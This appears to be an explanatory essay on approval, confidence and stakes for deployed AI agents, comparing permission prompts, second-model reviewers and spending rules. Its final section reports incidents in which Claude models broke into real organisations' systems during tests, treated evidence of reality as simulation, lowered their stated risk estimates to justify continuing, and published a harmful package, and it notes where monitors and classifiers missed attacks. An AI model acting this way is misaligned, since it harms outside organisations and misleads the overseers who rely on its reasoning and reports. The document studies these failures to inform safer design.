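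A useful note from the supplier agent might record that the agent read the account number on the March invoice, had a credence of 0.95 in it at the time, and has not confirmed it by telephone. If the company later learns that the March invoice was forged, the agent can find the other claims that came from the invoice and any draft orders that relied on them. If the note gave only the account number, the agent would have to check everything again or keep paying the forger.

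## When deployed agents proceed, ask or stop

An agent with good evidence that an account number is correct may still need to ask before paying into that account. The rules Anthropic and OpenAI published for their agents in 2026 depend mostly on what an action could damage and whether the user asked for it, and much less on how sure the agent is of the facts behind it.

### Fixed approval rules

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, have the most detailed approval rules. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted set of files and permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*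 that Codex can by default read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands that stay inside the sandbox. It has to wait for the user before doing anything else, even making a routine network call.

OpenAI says it aims to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit. A fixed boundary only roughly separates the two, because an agent can make a damaging edit inside the permitted folders without asking for approval but must ask before making a harmless network call. The rule is also the same whether the agent is 99% or 51% sure that a command is correct.

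Fixed rules also treat each action separately. If each of 500 permitted commands has an independent 0.1% chance of doing damage, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, even though no single command seems risky enough to ask about.

### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concern safe commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. To test how well people review requests, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

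The testers weren't risking projects of their own, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But many real users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, warn that users of Cursor, another coding tool, stop reading requests carefully after seeing enough of them.

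An example from OpenAI shows how much attention frequent approval requests can waste. In an illustrative snapshot of the company's own use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer rejected seven of them. A person spending ten seconds on each of the 720 requests would need two hours. If all seven rejected actions were dangerous and the person noticed only 5% of dangerous requests, they would stop 0.35 of the seven on average. If a filter instead forwarded only twenty requests, including six of the seven dangerous ones, and the person stopped 17% of the dangerous requests they saw, they would stop about one on average. Under these assumptions, asking less often would prevent more harm, even though the filter let one dangerous action through.

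What the agent asks about also matters. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Some of these rejections probably concern design preferences rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people do read plans. A plan also shows how its steps fit together. A purchasing manager who sees all ten steps of an order can notice that the agent will send the deposit before it confirms the account number. This would be harder to notice in ten separate requests that each seemed reasonable.

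### Approval by a second model

Both companies now let a second model answer most approval requests in the user's place. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a separate agent approves or rejects actions that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's documentation lists file edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network requests and a browser agent's first visit to a new website among these actions. Requests to operate an application on the user's computer still go to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer should block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive acts with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

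In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to review actions before they run. According to the documentation quoted in Willison (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier reads the conversation and checks whether the action matches what the user asked for. It blocks actions that go beyond the task, affect systems it doesn't recognise as trusted, or seem to result from hostile content the agent has read. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and auto mode caught Claude choosing a role with full administrative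 control.

In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes were independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about sixteen. Commands that auto mode missed were therefore also more likely to be approved by people, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

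With a miss rate of 11%, an agent that attempts ten dangerous commands over several months has a 69% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the misses are independent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the kinds of work they did may explain part of the gap. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

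There are fewer published error rates for Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without review and 5.83% with Auto-review, although OpenAI released a new version shortly before these results appeared. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop.

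Auto mode seems to do much worse when the user's request leaves it unclear what the agent may do. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous permission scenarios from software operations. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier.

This is compatible with the 89% figure because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas here the danger depended on what the user had authorised. When a request is incomplete, the agent has to assume something about what the user wants, and the classifier must judge that assumption from the same incomplete conversation. Anthropic keeps revising the classifier, so the current version may do better.

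Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule counts blocked actions over the task but doesn't add up the risk of approved ones, so the 500 slightly risky commands in the earlier example would never trigger it if the classifier approved each one.

Some of auto mode's rules have the classifier check what is at stake before it decides. It checks whether there are unsaved changes when a command could discard them, and whether the destination is public or private when the agent is about to publish code. Other rules allow no judgement. Auto mode should never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Such a rule is sensible where an error would do so much harm that no realistic credence could justify the action.

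### Purchases, payments and messages

Personal assistants do more varied work, so it is harder to list in advance what they should ask about. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously and work in the applications a user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists approvals among the user's controls. Like dots, ChatGPT's agents can spend money, through a Wallet feature that Bonk (2026) describes in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*.

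A user might tell an agent to ask before it spends more than $50. This rule depends on the stakes of a single purchase, so the agent could still make ten $40 purchases without asking. A monthly allowance of $100 would stop it at the third purchase. Neither rule depends on how sure the agent is that the user wants the item.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains an example much closer to the supplier agent. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This rule reflects both confidence and stakes, because the change is a warning sign and a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

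Suppose a bill is for $1,000, a wrong payment loses all of it, and asking the user costs $2 of their time and always catches a mistake if there is one. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong account is above 0.2%. With the usual account, that chance might be 0.01%, an expected loss of 10 cents. With changed details, it might be 5%, an expected loss of $50. Rough estimates are enough to make the right choice in both cases.

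When asked to send a message, an agent may also be unsure what the user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this before sending it, but should leave the decision to the user.

| Mechanism | Does it respond to confidence? | Does it respond to stakes? | Does it track risk over the task? |
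|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or fixed approval list | No | Roughly, by type of action | No |
| Review by a second model | Not directly; auto mode checks whether the user asked for the action | Yes | No; auto mode counts blocked actions |
| Approval of a whole plan | Only through the user's judgement | Only through the user's judgement | The user can consider the steps together |
| Spending limit for each purchase | No | Yes | No |
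| Monthly allowance | No | Yes | Yes, for money |
| Question when bank details change | Yes | Yes | No |

### Guidelines on assuming and asking

Approval rules can't cover every gap in a request, so developers also write guidelines for the model's own judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. They should avoid irreversible actions where they can, keep their actions in proportion to the goal and reduce bad surprises, and they must weigh these aims against finishing the task quickly. OpenAI describes these considerations as an aid to consistent choices, not a mechanical rule.

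OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Cornelißen reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently.

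Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question, but it prevents an error only if the user can object before the action takes effect. If the supplier agent writes in a draft order that it has assumed delivery to the Leeds warehouse, the manager can correct this before the order is sent. If the agent has already sent the order, the manager can only use the note to find out what went wrong.

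The new guidelines also address agents that come to treat remembered guesses as facts. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should not treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. An agent that is 97% sure a manager would approve a payment still doesn't have the manager's approval. Automatic review doesn't necessarily conflict with this principle, since a user who selects that mode has chosen to let a model decide. But the principle is a reason to tell users clearly what they are delegating, especially when automatic review is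 the default.

Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases. The bill with changed bank details may be one of these, since nearly everyone would want the agent to ask. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI has made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's focus on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under either approach, the model often has to judge whether an error would be serious enough to justify asking a question. The abstention experiments give some reason to doubt that models do this well, since many models hardly adjusted to a stated penalty. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

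The new Model Spec removes part of this judgement with a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or test. A model that thinks a simulation 95% likely must still act as if the effects were real. This is acceptance in Bratman's sense, like the house builders' cautious assumption about prices. The rule is cautious because wrongly assuming the surroundings are simulated may harm strangers, which is worse than failing a test by wrongly assuming they are real.

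### A premise that models did not reopen

Anthropic's models made the second kind of mistake in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents during security evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

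Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, correctly recognised that its test environment was a simulation. It then reached the real internet and kept treating everything it found there as simulated.

Researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described new evidence as real for only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the result as part of the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for the other 27%. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly, but it rarely did so once it was working on a task that depended on the system being simulated.

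The researchers also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which it acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88%, soon after it had decided to publish a harmful package in a public software repository. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%. Around action 1,400, the model published the package and outside computers began to install it. A mistake would do the most harm at this point, but the share was close to zero.

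In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if harming a real target is less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. At 1%, the limit rises to 99. The model had received no new evidence, so it seems to have adjusted its credence to fit its decision. When it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

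Almost every later action depended on the same premise about whether the internet was real, so a single reliable test of it would have protected the rest of the run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions. Even a slow test would have been worthwhile, but Mythos 5 never ran one systematically.

Stronger evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. The researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to publish the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there in every run. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

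When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now considers their reasoning biased and their actions reckless. The rerun experiments fit this view, since a model that sincerely believed in the simulation should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. Mythos 5 behaved more as if it had accepted the premise for the task and no longer let its confidence in it affect its actions. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and analysis of its internal states gave only weak evidence that what it wrote differed from what it represented internally.

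Reminders of the task's limits helped only briefly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when it read this message immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. A permission rule given at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches a dangerous step. Designers should repeat the rule just before such steps or enforce it in code.

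The other incidents involved different failures. An internal research model did test whether its surroundings were real, but concluded that it was in a full replica of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so asking about authorisation might have prevented the incident. Agents can choose to stop only if their designers have given them a way to do so. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

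Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

A second model would have prevented some of the harm. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. It should have checked that premise, as the payment program should check the account number it accepts from the supplier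 agent. A reviewer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a direct check of whether the agent's computer can reach the internet.
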